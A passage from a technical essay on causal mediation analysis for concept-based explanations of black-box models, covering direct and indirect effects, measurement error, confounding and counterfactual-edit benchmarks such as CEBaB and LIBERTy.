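In the second row, the total effect is zero because the direct and indirect effects cancel. In the third row, smoking raises the score by 0.8 even though both natural effects are zero. The average score doesn't change with more smoking alone or more damage alone, but it rises when both increase. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only alongside aspirin. The treatment cures this patient, but it has no natural direct effect.

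The two natural effects therefore don't always add up to the total effect. Pearl proves that the total equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from s₁ back to s₀. In linear models, this is the sum of the two effects. A builder who reports an effect as "30 per cent direct and 70 per cent mediated" has assumed that the two concepts don't interact. The interventional indirect effect counts the interaction as mediated only because its formula holds smoking at s₁.

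### Direct relative to which concepts?

An effect is direct if no other concept in the graph mediates it, so whether it is direct depends on which concepts the graph includes. Suppose f infers damage from the area of white shadow on the scan. Adding that area to the graph removes damage's direct effect on the score. Every concept affects a black box only through its input, so a detailed enough list of input features would leave no high-level concept with a direct arrow to the score. "Smoking has a direct effect" therefore means that smoking has an effect that passes through none of the other concepts in the graph.

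A mediated effect can also combine facts about two systems. In the running example it is 0.8 × 1, where the 0.8 describes lungs and the 1 describes f. A drug that halved the damage from smoking would reduce the mediated effect to 0.4 with the model unchanged, and so would replacing the model with Ŷ = 0.5D. Someone who monitors only the mediated effect couldn't distinguish these two changes, so the builder should report the two factors separately and label the first as world structure.

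Pearl makes a similar point with a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant without it, while its direct effect reflects a more stable biological relationship.

In discrimination cases, the legal question is usually about the direct effect. Pearl cites a 1996 American ruling in which the test was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The natural direct effect is a literal translation of this test. By the same standard, the running example's model doesn't penalise smoking. Someone forecasting how scores would change if fewer people smoked would still need the total effect of 0.8.

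### What each effect requires

An experimenter can estimate the controlled direct effect by randomising both smoking and damage. Without an experiment, the analyst must measure enough variables to rule out confounding between smoking and the score and between damage and the score.

Natural effects need a further condition. Given some background variables that neither smoking nor damage affects, Ŷ(s₁, d) must be independent of D(s₀). This condition relates one patient's score at one level of smoking to the same patient's damage at another. No ordinary experiment can check it, as the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed out in 1992, because nobody can observe a patient under both conditions. The condition holds automatically in a loop-free SCM with independent noise terms. If nothing confounds smoking and damage either, Pearl's formulas need only observed quantities:

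NDE = Σ_d [E(Ŷ | s₁, d) − E(Ŷ | s₀, d)] · P(d | s₀),

NIE = Σ_d E(Ŷ | s₀, d) · [P(d | s₁) − P(d | s₀)].

For Ŷ = D, the first bracket is zero at every level of damage, so the natural direct effect is zero.

In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved that a version of "sequential ignorability" is enough to identify the average mediated effect. Under this assumption, the treatment is as good as random given the background variables, and the mediator is then as good as random given the treatment and those variables. They warn that the assumption may be too strong in many applications.

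An auditor with access to f can compute the natural direct effect for a patient whose smoking is currently at s₀ by changing the smoking entry, keeping the scan and rerunning the model. The natural indirect effect requires the scan that this patient would have had after smoking more. Rerunning f can't produce it, because the scan depends on the patient's lungs.

The effect through one concept is harder to isolate when another concept affects both it and the score. Suppose smoking causes inflammation, inflammation worsens damage, and f's score depends on both through the scan. To isolate the effect through damage alone, inflammation would need its high-smoking value where it affects damage and its low-smoking value where it affects the score, but no patient can have both. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) calls a variable like inflammation a "recanting witness". According to *Causal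 Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025), data cannot identify the natural effects through damage here without further assumptions about the equations, even if the analyst has measured inflammation. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) concludes that unpacking every chain between a treatment and a mediator is practically infeasible.

This pattern is common in concept graphs, since it appears whenever a concept affects both a later concept and the output. Assuming linear equations removes the difficulty, but then the answer depends on that assumption.

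Interventional effects require weaker assumptions. There must still be no unmeasured confounding between treatment and mediator, treatment and outcome, or mediator and outcome, but the analyst may adjust for inflammation in the last case. Interventional effects also require positivity, meaning that every relevant level of the mediator has a nonzero probability in every relevant group of patients, which fails when two concepts determine each other.

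In 2017, Stijn Vansteelandt and Rhian Daniel extended interventional effects to several mediators. For mediators M₁ to M_J and a treatment that changes from a to a*, the effect through mediator j is

IE_j = E[Y(a*, M_j(a*), M₋ⱼ(a))] − E[Y(a*, M_j(a), M₋ⱼ(a))],

where M₋ⱼ stands for all the other mediators and the analyst draws the mediator values at random as before. The total effect is then

TE = DE + Σⱼ IE_j + IE_μ.

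DE is the direct effect and IE_μ is a remainder that comes from dependence among the mediators. Loh and colleagues developed this approach further in 2022. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) explains that the approach is appealing because its terms remain identifiable when the order of the mediators is unknown or they share hidden causes. Natural effects through single mediators lack this advantage. *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2018) shows that an analyst cannot compute them from observed data alone when two mediators share a hidden cause, and that analysing one mediator at a time increases the bias.

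*Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes* estimates how much the risk of diabetes in pregnancy would fall if women who had experienced childhood adversity had the same distribution of body mass index, or of depression, as women who hadn't.

An interventional effect can exist even if no individual has a mediated effect. Suppose smoking damages lungs only among patients at clinic A, and f uses lung damage only for patients at clinic B. Then smoking doesn't affect any patient's score through lung damage. But if the analyst pools the clinics and draws damage values at random, some clinic B patients are assigned values from clinic A's smokers, and their scores rise. Drawing separately within each clinic would solve this, provided the analyst knew that the clinic mattered.

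### A missing or badly measured mediator

If the builder never recorded damage, regressing the score on smoking gives a slope of 0.8, all of which appears as a direct effect because the graph contains no other concept. This is correct relative to a one-concept graph, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that f uses the smoking history.

If damage is recorded inaccurately, part of its mediated effect still appears as a direct effect of smoking. Suppose a radiologist's grade is M = D + E, where the error E has variance 0.36 and is unrelated to everything else. Among patients who smoke the same amount, true damage has variance 0.36 and the grade has variance 0.72. Half of the remaining variation in the grade is therefore error, so the grade's regression slope is 0.5 instead of 1. A one-unit increase in smoking raises the grade by 0.8, so the apparent mediated effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.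 The regression attributes the other 0.4 to a direct effect of smoking, although f does not depend on smoking directly.

| Variance of the grading error | Apparent direct effect | Apparent mediated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Damage not recorded | 0.80 | 0 |

The false direct effect arises because, among patients with the same grade, heavier smokers have worse lungs on average, so smoking provides information that the grade misses. More data or a more flexible surrogate won't help, because 0.4S + 0.5M is the best possible prediction of the score from these two concepts. Training for fidelity favours the mistake, since the grade alone accounts for 74 per cent of the variance in the score, and the grade and smoking together account for 82 per cent.

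A grade with this much error still has a correlation of 0.86 with true damage, which most people would consider good. It performs badly here because smoking already predicts most of the damage, and the grade has to capture the rest. If smoking and damage had a correlation of 0.95, the same grading error would turn 0.75 of a total effect of 0.95 into a false direct effect. Closely related concepts therefore need the most accurate labels. An auditor who measures qualifications crudely could likewise accuse a fair hiring model of discrimination if the groups differ in qualifications.

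A second radiologist's grade can fix this if the two radiologists make unrelated errors. Among patients who smoke the same amount, the second grade has a covariance of 0.36 with both the score and the first grade. The ratio of these covariances gives the correct slope of 1 for damage, so the estimated direct effect of smoking is zero. Statisticians call the second grade an instrumental variable, which is a variable related to the one of interest but unrelated to the error or confounder that causes the bias. The method fails if a blurred scan misleads both radiologists in the same way.

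### Hidden causes of both the mediator and the output

Accurate labels don't protect against an omitted input that f uses and that varies with damage. Suppose the black box is again Ŷ = D + 0.5R, where R is image contrast, but contrast is now unrelated to smoking and has a correlation of 0.6 with U, the part of the damage that smoking doesn't cause. This could happen if clinics in polluted areas see more of that damage and use high-contrast scanners.

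Smoking again has a total effect of 0.8, all of it through damage. But regressing the score on smoking and damage gives slopes of −0.4 and 1.5. The builder would conclude that smoking has a mediated effect of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and that f directly lowers the score by 0.4 for each unit of smoking. These estimates are wrong because, among patients with equally damaged lungs, heavier smokers have less damage from other causes and so tend to have lower-contrast scans. Randomising smoking wouldn't help, since the confounding in this example is between damage and the score, and nothing confounds smoking.

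Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis for this sort of problem. In a linear model, the analyst assumes a correlation between the noise in the damage equation and the noise in the score equation, then calculates the effects. In this example, the direct effect is −0.40 with a correlation of 0, −0.23 at 0.3, zero at 0.6 and +0.31 at 0.8. All four correlations fit the data equally well, so publishing the range of effects would at least show that the sign is uncertain.

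Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, tried to remove a related kind of confounding from concept labels. They used the same bird photographs as Sani and colleagues. For 112 of the 312 attributes, a network given the photograph predicted the annotators' answers better than the species average did. This may be because annotators and networks both respond to the surroundings. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, an annotator marked the back as definitely green, apparently because of the image's colour and reflections, although the species average for that attribute is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

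Their model has a true label y, the concept d that is relevant to it, the recorded concept c and a hidden context u:

d = f₁(y) + ε,  c = d + h(u).

The context also affects the image. If it is independent of the label, averaging the recorded concept over all images with the same label turns h(u) into a constant, so E[c | y] = f₁(y) + constant. The label acts as the instrument. The method has three steps:

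1. Replace each recorded concept with its average for that label.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image.
3. Train a second model to predict the label from the predicted concepts.

In simulations, the ordinary method stayed biased as the sample grew, and the new method came closer to the true concepts. On the bird images, the correct species was among the model's five best guesses 49.3 per cent of the time, up from 39.5 per cent. For the cormorant, the predicted value for a green back was 0.11. The average rank correlation between the concepts predicted from images and those predicted from labels also rose, from 0.406 to 0.508, but this is weak evidence because the method trains the image network on the label-based values.

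The method assumes that labels cause concepts, that concepts cause the image, that the context's contribution adds to the concept, and that the context is independent of the label. The last assumption is doubtful for birds, because seabirds presumably appear against water more often than finches do. Averaging over seabird photographs would then not remove any bias that the water causes.

The problems are worse for distillation. The label would have to be the black box's score, which the image causes, so any context that f reads affects the score and violates the independence assumption. Averaging also removes the distinction between concepts. In the smoking data, the average damage at a given score is Ŷ and the average smoking is 0.8Ŷ, so after "debiasing" the two concepts are perfectly correlated and no regression can separate their effects. The same happens with any yes-or-no label, since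 each averaged concept then has only two values.

### Direct effects that look mediated

A surrogate can also make the opposite mistake and show a direct effect as a mediated one. Suppose the black box does use the smoking history, with Ŷ = D + 0.5S. Smoking has a total effect of 1.3, of which 0.5 is direct. The builder's graph is S → D → Ŷ, without an arrow from smoking to the score, and a network computes the damage node from the patient's whole file. If that network outputs D + 0.5S, the surrogate reproduces the score exactly, but its graph shows the entire effect of 1.3 as mediated.

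This leakage hides a direct effect, and checking the node against the annotations may not reveal the leakage. If the annotators recorded only whether damage was above average, a node equal to D + 0.5S would match their labels for 93 per cent of patients. A node that outputs probabilities could match the labels for every patient and still encode smoking.

According to Moreira and colleagues, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez found in a 2022 paper that such "soft" concepts leak. They also argued that using "hard" yes-or-no concepts shouldn't reduce performance if the concepts are complete and the model captures how they depend on one another. A large drop in fidelity after switching to hard concepts would then suggest that the soft ones had been carrying other information.

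But hard concepts discard real detail about damage as well as leaked information about smoking. Losing that detail is enough to give smoking a false direct effect, as in the earlier example of the coarse damage label. So if the direct effect grows after the switch from soft to hard concepts, we can't tell whether the soft node was hiding a real effect or the hard node created a false one.

A better check is to measure damage very accurately for a few hundred patients and regress the node's value on both measured damage and smoking. The slope on smoking is 0.5 for the leaking node and should be zero for a node that doesn't leak. Accuracy matters because measurement errors would also produce a slope on smoking.

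### DiConStruct's "total concept effect"

In DiConStruct, Moreira and colleagues define the attribution for concept k as

TCE(C_k := a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(C_k := a)) − P(Ŷ = 1),

where a is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". They call this the total concept effect. But because their counterfactuals hold the other concept predictions fixed, a concept's descendants don't respond, and the quantity is a direct effect.

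Changing one concept while holding the others at the values the surrogate predicted for a case gives the concept's controlled direct effect on the score for that case. This is also the natural direct effect for that case, because the other concepts had those values before the change. It equals the total effect only if the concept has no path to the score through another concept, as in the graph without arrows between concepts.

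The earlier invented payment had a 0.9 probability of "suspicious device", a 0.2 probability of "good customer history" and a fraud score of 0.61. Suppose the graph also has an arrow of strength −0.4 from customer history to suspicious device. If we raise the history probability to 0.95 and hold the device probability at 0.9, the score falls to 0.10, and the published formula gives an attribution of −0.50. If we let the device probability change in response to the history, the score falls to 0.05 and the total effect is −0.56. On the log-odds scale, where the arrows' contributions add, the formula misses a quarter of the total effect.

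In the global variant, this means that the arrows between concepts don't affect the attributions once the concept predictions are given, which may be one reason the attribution spread was so similar across the four graphs. The paper presents a fraud explanation as a graph beside a bar chart of attributions. The bars include only the last arrow of each path in the graph, though a reader would naturally assume they include the whole path. According to the paper's appendix, a causal graph allows both direct and indirect effects to serve as attributions, but the formula implements only the direct effect.

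The direct effect, though misnamed, is the right quantity for an auditor who wants to know how f responds when one concept in the file changes and the others stay the same. An analyst who wants to predict scores after a real change in customers' behaviour needs a true total effect instead. This is easy to compute from the same surrogate by recalculating every descendant of the changed concept before the score, but it would be only as reliable as the arrows between concepts.

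### CCW-Net: a direct effect fixed at zero

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma et al., 2026) uses mediation analysis to train a network as well as to evaluate one. Its system, CCW-Net, keeps a frozen network up to its last hidden layer and replaces what comes after. An encoder turns the hidden layer into one vector per concept. The vector's length represents how strongly the concept is present, and its direction can represent how the concept appears in that case. A head h then computes the output from these vectors alone.

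Let M be the set of concept vectors and h(0) the output when all of them are zero. Let Δⱼ be the change in output from h(0) when only concept j's vector is switched on. The main penalties are:

- Necessity: Σ ‖h(M with vector j swapped) − h(M)‖², summed over the concepts labelled absent. The swapped-in vector is one that the concept might have had if it were present.
- Sufficiency: ‖h(0) + Σ Δⱼ − Y‖², where the sum covers the concepts labelled present and Y is the target output.
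- Independence: ‖h(M) − h(0) − Σ Δⱼ‖², where the sum covers all concepts.

Training minimises the average of each penalty over the data. An optional fourth penalty discourages solutions that rely on only a few of the concepts present.

To evaluate a model, Rountree and colleagues match similar test inputs that differ in one pair of mutually exclusive concepts, such as "climb" and "dive". They mix concept vectors from the matched inputs and measure how much each vector changes the output. The score is the share of this effect that comes from concepts labelled present. For the bird photographs, which lack such pairs, they instead set concepts to absent one at a time. The table shows these shares as percentages, with 95 per cent intervals over ten training runs.

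| Task | CCW-Net with the penalties | CCW-Net without them | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5 ± 2.2 | 88.1 ± 4.3 | 50.0 ± 6.2 |
| Car racing game | 89.8 ± 2.5 | 87.5 ± 4.9 | 33.1 ± 1.6 |
| Bird species | not trained | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |

The comparison model is an earlier concept wrapper for the first two tasks and a concept bottleneck model for the birds. On the control tasks, its shares are what an even spread of the effect over all the concepts would give, even though it predicts the concepts with at least 90 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can predict concepts well without relying on the right ones. Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture, and the penalties add little on the racing task. The version that scored 89.8 per cent on that task had an action error of 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier wrapper,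 although both could complete the track.

The system is sensitive to errors in the concept labels. In a separate set of aircraft runs, corrupting 10 per cent of the labels reduced the share from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent, while accuracy on the pursuit concepts fell only from 96.4 to 96.2 per cent.

Because the head receives only the concept vectors, the input has no direct effect on the wrapper's output. This is true by design for any data, so it isn't a finding about aircraft or birds. A lot of other information can still leak through the concept vectors, since each vector in the aircraft model has 16 numbers and the labels constrain only its length. Rountree and colleagues tested this by adding a placebo concept that should have had no effect. Without the penalties, the placebo carried 98.2 per cent of the effect in the smaller of their aircraft models, even though task error and concept accuracy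 were normal. The penalties reduced this to 28.2 per cent, which is still a lot for a meaningless concept.

Two of the penalties also build in assumptions about what makes a good explanation. Under the necessity penalty, an absent concept shouldn't affect the output, but a fraud detector may reasonably raise its score because "good customer history" is absent. The independence penalty requires the concepts' contributions to be additive, which rules out a black box such as Ŷ = S × D. A wrapper that faithfully imitated either model would therefore be penalized.

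The vocabulary of CCW-Net can also mislead, because the "treatment" is a concept's label and the "mediator" is that same concept's vector. An arrow from the concept straight to the output would therefore represent its indirect effect. The method has no arrows between concepts and doesn't measure whether one concept acts through another. Rountree and colleagues describe extending it to graphs with such arrows as a natural next step.

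They are right to limit their causal claims to the trained wrapper, which takes only a hidden layer from the frozen network and never uses the network's original output layer. For the birds, the wrapper was trained to predict the correct species instead of the frozen network's answer, so it isn't a surrogate for the network. If an aircraft policy reacted to something outside the four concepts, such as airspeed, its original output layer could use that information directly. The wrapper would have to encode it in the vector for "climb" or lose it, and in both cases airspeed's direct effect in the wrapper would be zero.

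## Testing the graph by changing concepts in the input

Anyone with access to the black box can test a distilled graph by changing concepts in the input. With the inaccurate damage grades, the surrogate was 0.4S + 0.5M, so its graph has an arrow of strength 0.4 from smoking to the score. If that arrow is right, raising the smoking entry in a patient's file by one unit without changing the scan should raise the score by 0.4. The auditor makes this edit, runs f on both versions of the file, and gets the same score. These two runs refute the arrow, which no amount of extra patient data could have removed.

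An auditor can test the graph by changing a concept in a file and comparing the model's outputs for the two versions. Most scientists can't intervene like this. An epidemiologist, for example, can't make people smoke. The auditor can repeat the comparison on thousands of files, but the hard part is making the second version of each.

### From a pair of inputs to an error measure

The test has five steps:

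1. Choose an input x and a change to one concept. Decide which other concepts may change with it.
2. Make an edited input x′ that carries out the change.
3. Ask someone who didn't make the edit to label x′, to confirm that the right concepts changed.
4. Run the black box on both inputs and record f(x′) − f(x).
5. Compute the change that the surrogate predicts for the same edit, without showing it f(x′). (The local variant of DiConStruct normally receives the black box's score, so here it should get only f(x).)

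Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, score an explanation by its average error over n such pairs:

error = (1/n) Σ Dist(f(x′) − f(x), predicted change).

For a single risk score, Dist can be the absolute difference between the actual and predicted changes. A classifier returns a probability for each class, so both changes are vectors, and Abraham and colleagues use three distances: cosine distance, which compares only directions; the difference in length; and Euclidean (L2) distance. Suppose an edit moves two class probabilities by (+0.4, −0.4) and the surrogate predicts (+0.2, −0.2). The cosine distance is 0, and the other two are both 0.28. If the surrogate had predicted (−0.4, +0.4), the difference in length would be 0 even though the prediction is in the opposite direction. The error of a surrogate that always predicts no change is also a useful baseline, because many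 edits have small effects and that surrogate may do well.

An average effect is easier to estimate than individual ones. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept as

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C=1)] − E[f(X) | do(C=0)].

This average can be zero even when the concept affects every output. When the auditor changes the sex entry, the XOR loan model reverses every decision but still approves half of each group. A surrogate should therefore also pass the test on individual pairs.

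### Simulated and generated images

Researchers who draw the images themselves can make exact edits. Goyal and colleagues drew pictures of a single red or green bar and trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They varied how strongly colour was correlated with orientation in the training data, then redrew each test picture in the other colour to see whether the classifier relied on colour. In a second experiment, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers.

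Real photographs can't be redrawn with one concept changed, so Goyal and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and generates new ones. They used it either to generate both images of a pair from scratch or to regenerate a real image with the concept flipped. The table compares the resulting estimates of the concept's effect with the exact effect and with the plain difference in average output between images with and without the concept.

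| Training data | Exact effect | Both images generated | Real image edited | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red in 60% of horizontal and 40% of vertical bars | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red in 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red in 99% of horizontal and 50% of vertical bars | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Object in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
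| Object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The plain difference is too large in every row, even the first, where the classifier ignores colour. The fully generated pairs come close to the true effect, but editing real images misses about half the effect in most rows and nearly all of it in one. That is a serious weakness, because explaining a single decision means editing a real input. The same approach was accurate on coloured digits, where it gave 0.099 against an exact 0.094 in the most biased data set. Image generators have improved a lot since 2019, so these numbers are out of date, but checking the editor against known effects is still necessary.

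A generator can be confounded even if its images are realistic. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator may add cars when it is used to add bicycles, because the two occur together in its training data. In the example where the black box depends on both damage D and contrast R, Ŷ = D + 0.5R, a surrogate fitted to damage alone has a slope of 1.3 instead of 1.0. Suppose a generator trained on the same hospital's scans raises the contrast by 0.6 whenever it adds one unit of damage. The black box's score then rises by 1.3, as the surrogate predicted. The test misses the surrogate's error because the generator has learned the same correlation between damage and contrast.

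Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. Changing the class label should have a large effect on the output, and changing a random dummy concept should have almost none. They say that passing doesn't prove the estimates correct. The generator that adds contrast could pass both checks. Subtracting x from x′ would reveal more here, since a change in contrast affects the whole image and new damage should affect only part of it.

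### Edited restaurant reviews

People can edit the concepts in a text by hand. Abraham and colleagues started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and a review could describe each one positively, negatively or not at all. A worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" and keep the comment about a rude waiter. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers labelled each text's aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the label the edit was meant to produce.

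People also rated the edited texts in CEBaB, so a model's responses can be compared with those of human readers. Changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the rating predicted by a version of BERT trained on the reviews by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so BERT reacted about 45 per cent more strongly than people did. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, which is fair for food and noise but overstates the match for service and ambiance.

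They then tested several explanation methods and found that hardly any beat a simple baseline called matching. Matching looks for another real review with the aspect labels that the edited review would have, and uses the black box's output on that review instead. S-Learner, which fits a logistic regression from the concept labels to the black box's output, was one of the methods that failed to beat matching overall. The regression is essentially a distilled graph with no arrows between concepts.

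Language models can also rewrite the input. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) compared machine-written edits with matching. The edits gave better explanations of models on CEBaB, and for a while using them looked like the best available method.

### A benchmark with known equations

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) question that result. People and language models both tend to make small edits to an existing text, so a high score on CEBaB may partly reflect how well a model imitates human editing. Their benchmark instead generates each text from an explicit SCM, so one can compute what the counterfactual text should contain.

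One of its three data sets consists of interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence. A nurse's department depends on gender G (1 for men), a race code R and noise:

department = round(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + noise),

where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. One published pair starts with an African American man (R = 0) who works in psychiatry. A noise value of 0.8 would fit, since 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7 rounds to 2. Changing G to 0 and keeping the noise gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the counterfactual nurse is a woman in intensive care. GPT-4o wrote both interviews from the concept values, using the same template, the same background facts and no random sampling of words.

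The other data sets cover screening job applicants and diagnosing diseases from forum posts. Toker and colleagues used all three to test explanations of five models, from a small fine-tuned classifier to GPT-4o. The table shows averages over models and data sets. The error is the mean of the three distances. Order-faithfulness is how often an explanation ranks two concept changes in the same order as their true effects.

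| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a network fine-tuned on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on vectors of predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The language model's rewrites rank the changes about as well as chance. Toker and colleagues explain that the rewriter, Gemini 1.5 Pro, relies on its own assumptions about how concepts affect one another rather than on the process that generated the data. This is surely right, but the equations are invented, so knowledge of nursing wouldn't reveal the 0.5 in the formula for the department. The result is good evidence against using a language model to guess how a change spreads through an unfamiliar system, but it doesn't show that language models are bad at changing one concept and leaving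 the rest alone.

The benchmark also suits matching unusually well. Every concept that shapes the text is in the SCM, and the templates and background facts are drawn at random, so no unrecorded feature like image contrast can bias the comparison. Data from real clinics may contain such features. If the auditor of Ŷ = D + 0.5R compared a scan with real scans that showed one more unit of damage, those scans would also have more contrast, and the estimated effect would again be 1.3. In addition, the best matching method uses a fine-tuned DeBERTa network, and one of the five explained models is another fine-tuned DeBERTa. The method's error is 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

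Human annotators rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 on whether they read like the same person in a parallel world. They found 94 per cent of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85 per cent in the job applications. Some edits to an applicant's profile may therefore not appear in the written application.

### One concept, many possible edits

The effect of skin colour on Google's image labeller depended on how someone changed the colour. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such a change ambiguous. Their example is again total cholesterol, which is "medium" if exactly one of HDL and LDL is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is.

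The probability in the whole population is 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could be very good or very bad for a patient. Spirtes and Scheines accept three answers about the effect: the full range of probabilities, "can't tell", or an average weighted by how likely each version is. Weighting by the proportions in their population, which is the convention Xia and Bareinboim use, gives an average of 0.61. Spirtes and Scheines consider a single unqualified number misleading. A randomised trial of one drug would produce such a number, but would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have had the opposite effect on patients.

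An audit with a single editing tool has the same flaw, but an auditor can detect the ambiguity more easily than a doctor can. The auditor can make the same conceptual change in several ways and run f on each result. If the scores agree, the effect is what Spirtes and Scheines call determinate, at least for the kinds of edit the auditor tried. If they disagree, the concept is too coarse for this model and needs splitting. Whether a concept is too coarse can vary between models, because a black box that responds only to whether any damage is present will treat a faint shadow and a collapsed lobe alike.

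The auditor might avoid the ambiguity by choosing better concepts. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines a concept that is never ambiguous. Two images belong to the same group if showing either one to a person, animal or machine gives the same probability of some behaviour. The "visual cause" of the behaviour is the variable that records which group an image belongs to, so every way of setting it has the same effect on the behaviour by definition.

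For a deterministic black box, however, the groups are the sets of inputs that receive the same output. The visual cause of a score of 0.87 is then "being an image that f scores 0.87", which is precise but doesn't explain the score. Human concepts are useful because people understand them independently of f, but using them means accepting some ambiguity.

Chalupka and colleagues also prove a theorem about finding visual causes with few experiments. In their example, a hidden variable H adds a vertical bar to an image and independently makes a behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar in the image also makes the behaviour more likely, but the vertical bar has no effect on it. Suppose H is on half the time, and the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.3 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.4 if H is on. The observed images then fall into four groups, with probabilities 0.1 (no bars), 0.4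 (horizontal only), 0.5 (vertical only) and 0.8 (both). If an experimenter chooses the image without changing H, there are only two groups, with probabilities 0.3 (no horizontal bar) and 0.6 (horizontal bar).

Each causal group here consists of one or more whole observed groups. By the causal coarsening theorem, this is true for almost all distributions, so images that predict the same behaviour also have the same effect on it. An experimenter can therefore test one image from each observed group instead of every image. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

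The theorem is useful only when f takes other data besides the image, because otherwise the two groupings coincide. Suppose f is a risk model that takes both a scan and the patient's smoking history, and the auditor has only the scans and scores. Hardened arteries on the scan may predict the score because smoking causes them, even if f does not use the arteries. The theorem then allows the auditor to group the scans by predicted score and edit a few from each group.

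### Which other concepts should change too

When the nurse in the interview becomes a woman, should she stay in psychiatry? It depends on the question.

Changing gender while holding the department fixed shows how the black box responds to gender itself. The resulting change in its output is a direct effect. Discrimination audits require this kind of edit, as does any test of an arrow from a concept directly into Ŷ. DiConStruct's attributions are also direct effects, so they should be tested the same way.

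Predicting how scores would change if the world changed requires letting the department and everything else downstream of gender change too. This gives a total effect, which can be compared with the surrogate's only if the surrogate recomputes the same descendants. Causes of the edited concept should stay fixed in both cases, since changing whether someone smokes doesn't change the poverty that led to it.

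Only the first kind of edit tests the graph with evidence from the black box alone. For the second, the auditor has to decide how the other concepts respond, and the black box's outputs can't show whether that decision was right. For example, if the auditor lowers the smoking value in a patient's file, the score falls if the auditor also edits the scan to match and stays the same otherwise. The black box's output is correct for either version of the file.

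Changing one concept while holding everything else fixed can also produce nonsensical inputs. In the nurse data, changing an experienced nurse's age group from 46–55 to 24–32 while keeping 20 to 25 years of service would describe someone who started work as a child. The model will still return a score, but that score is little evidence of how it treats real nurses. Some concepts, such as mutually exclusive ones, can't be changed alone at all, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge.

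Toker and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for the language model that rewrote the job applications. They describe as best the version that keeps the causes of the edited concept fixed and lets its effects change. In their results, however, the version that keeps every other concept fixed did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. This is surprising because the correct answers in the benchmark are total effects. Perhaps the language model's guesses about how other concepts should change did more harm than leaving those changes out.

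The same distinction matters for their finding that GPT-4o reacts only weakly to demographic concepts, which they attribute to deliberate training. In the job applications, changing race moved GPT-4o's output by 0.42 (the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities), compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the fine-tuned models. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than any other model, at 0.72, while the equations imply 0.48. For all these figures, education, department and similar concepts could change along with race. To find out whether the model discriminates, an employer would need to repeat the test with those concepts held fixed.

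### Training the surrogate on edited inputs

Once a builder has pairs of original and edited inputs, the surrogate can learn from them instead of only facing them as a test. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, train a second network g to imitate a black box f on both. Simplified, the training loss is

L = CE(f(x), g(x)) + λ·CE(f(x′), g(x, edit)),

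where CE measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary distillation. In the second, g sees the original review and a marker that describes an edit, such as "food becomes negative", and has to predict what f would return for the edited review. After training, g can estimate the effect of an edit that nobody has carried out.

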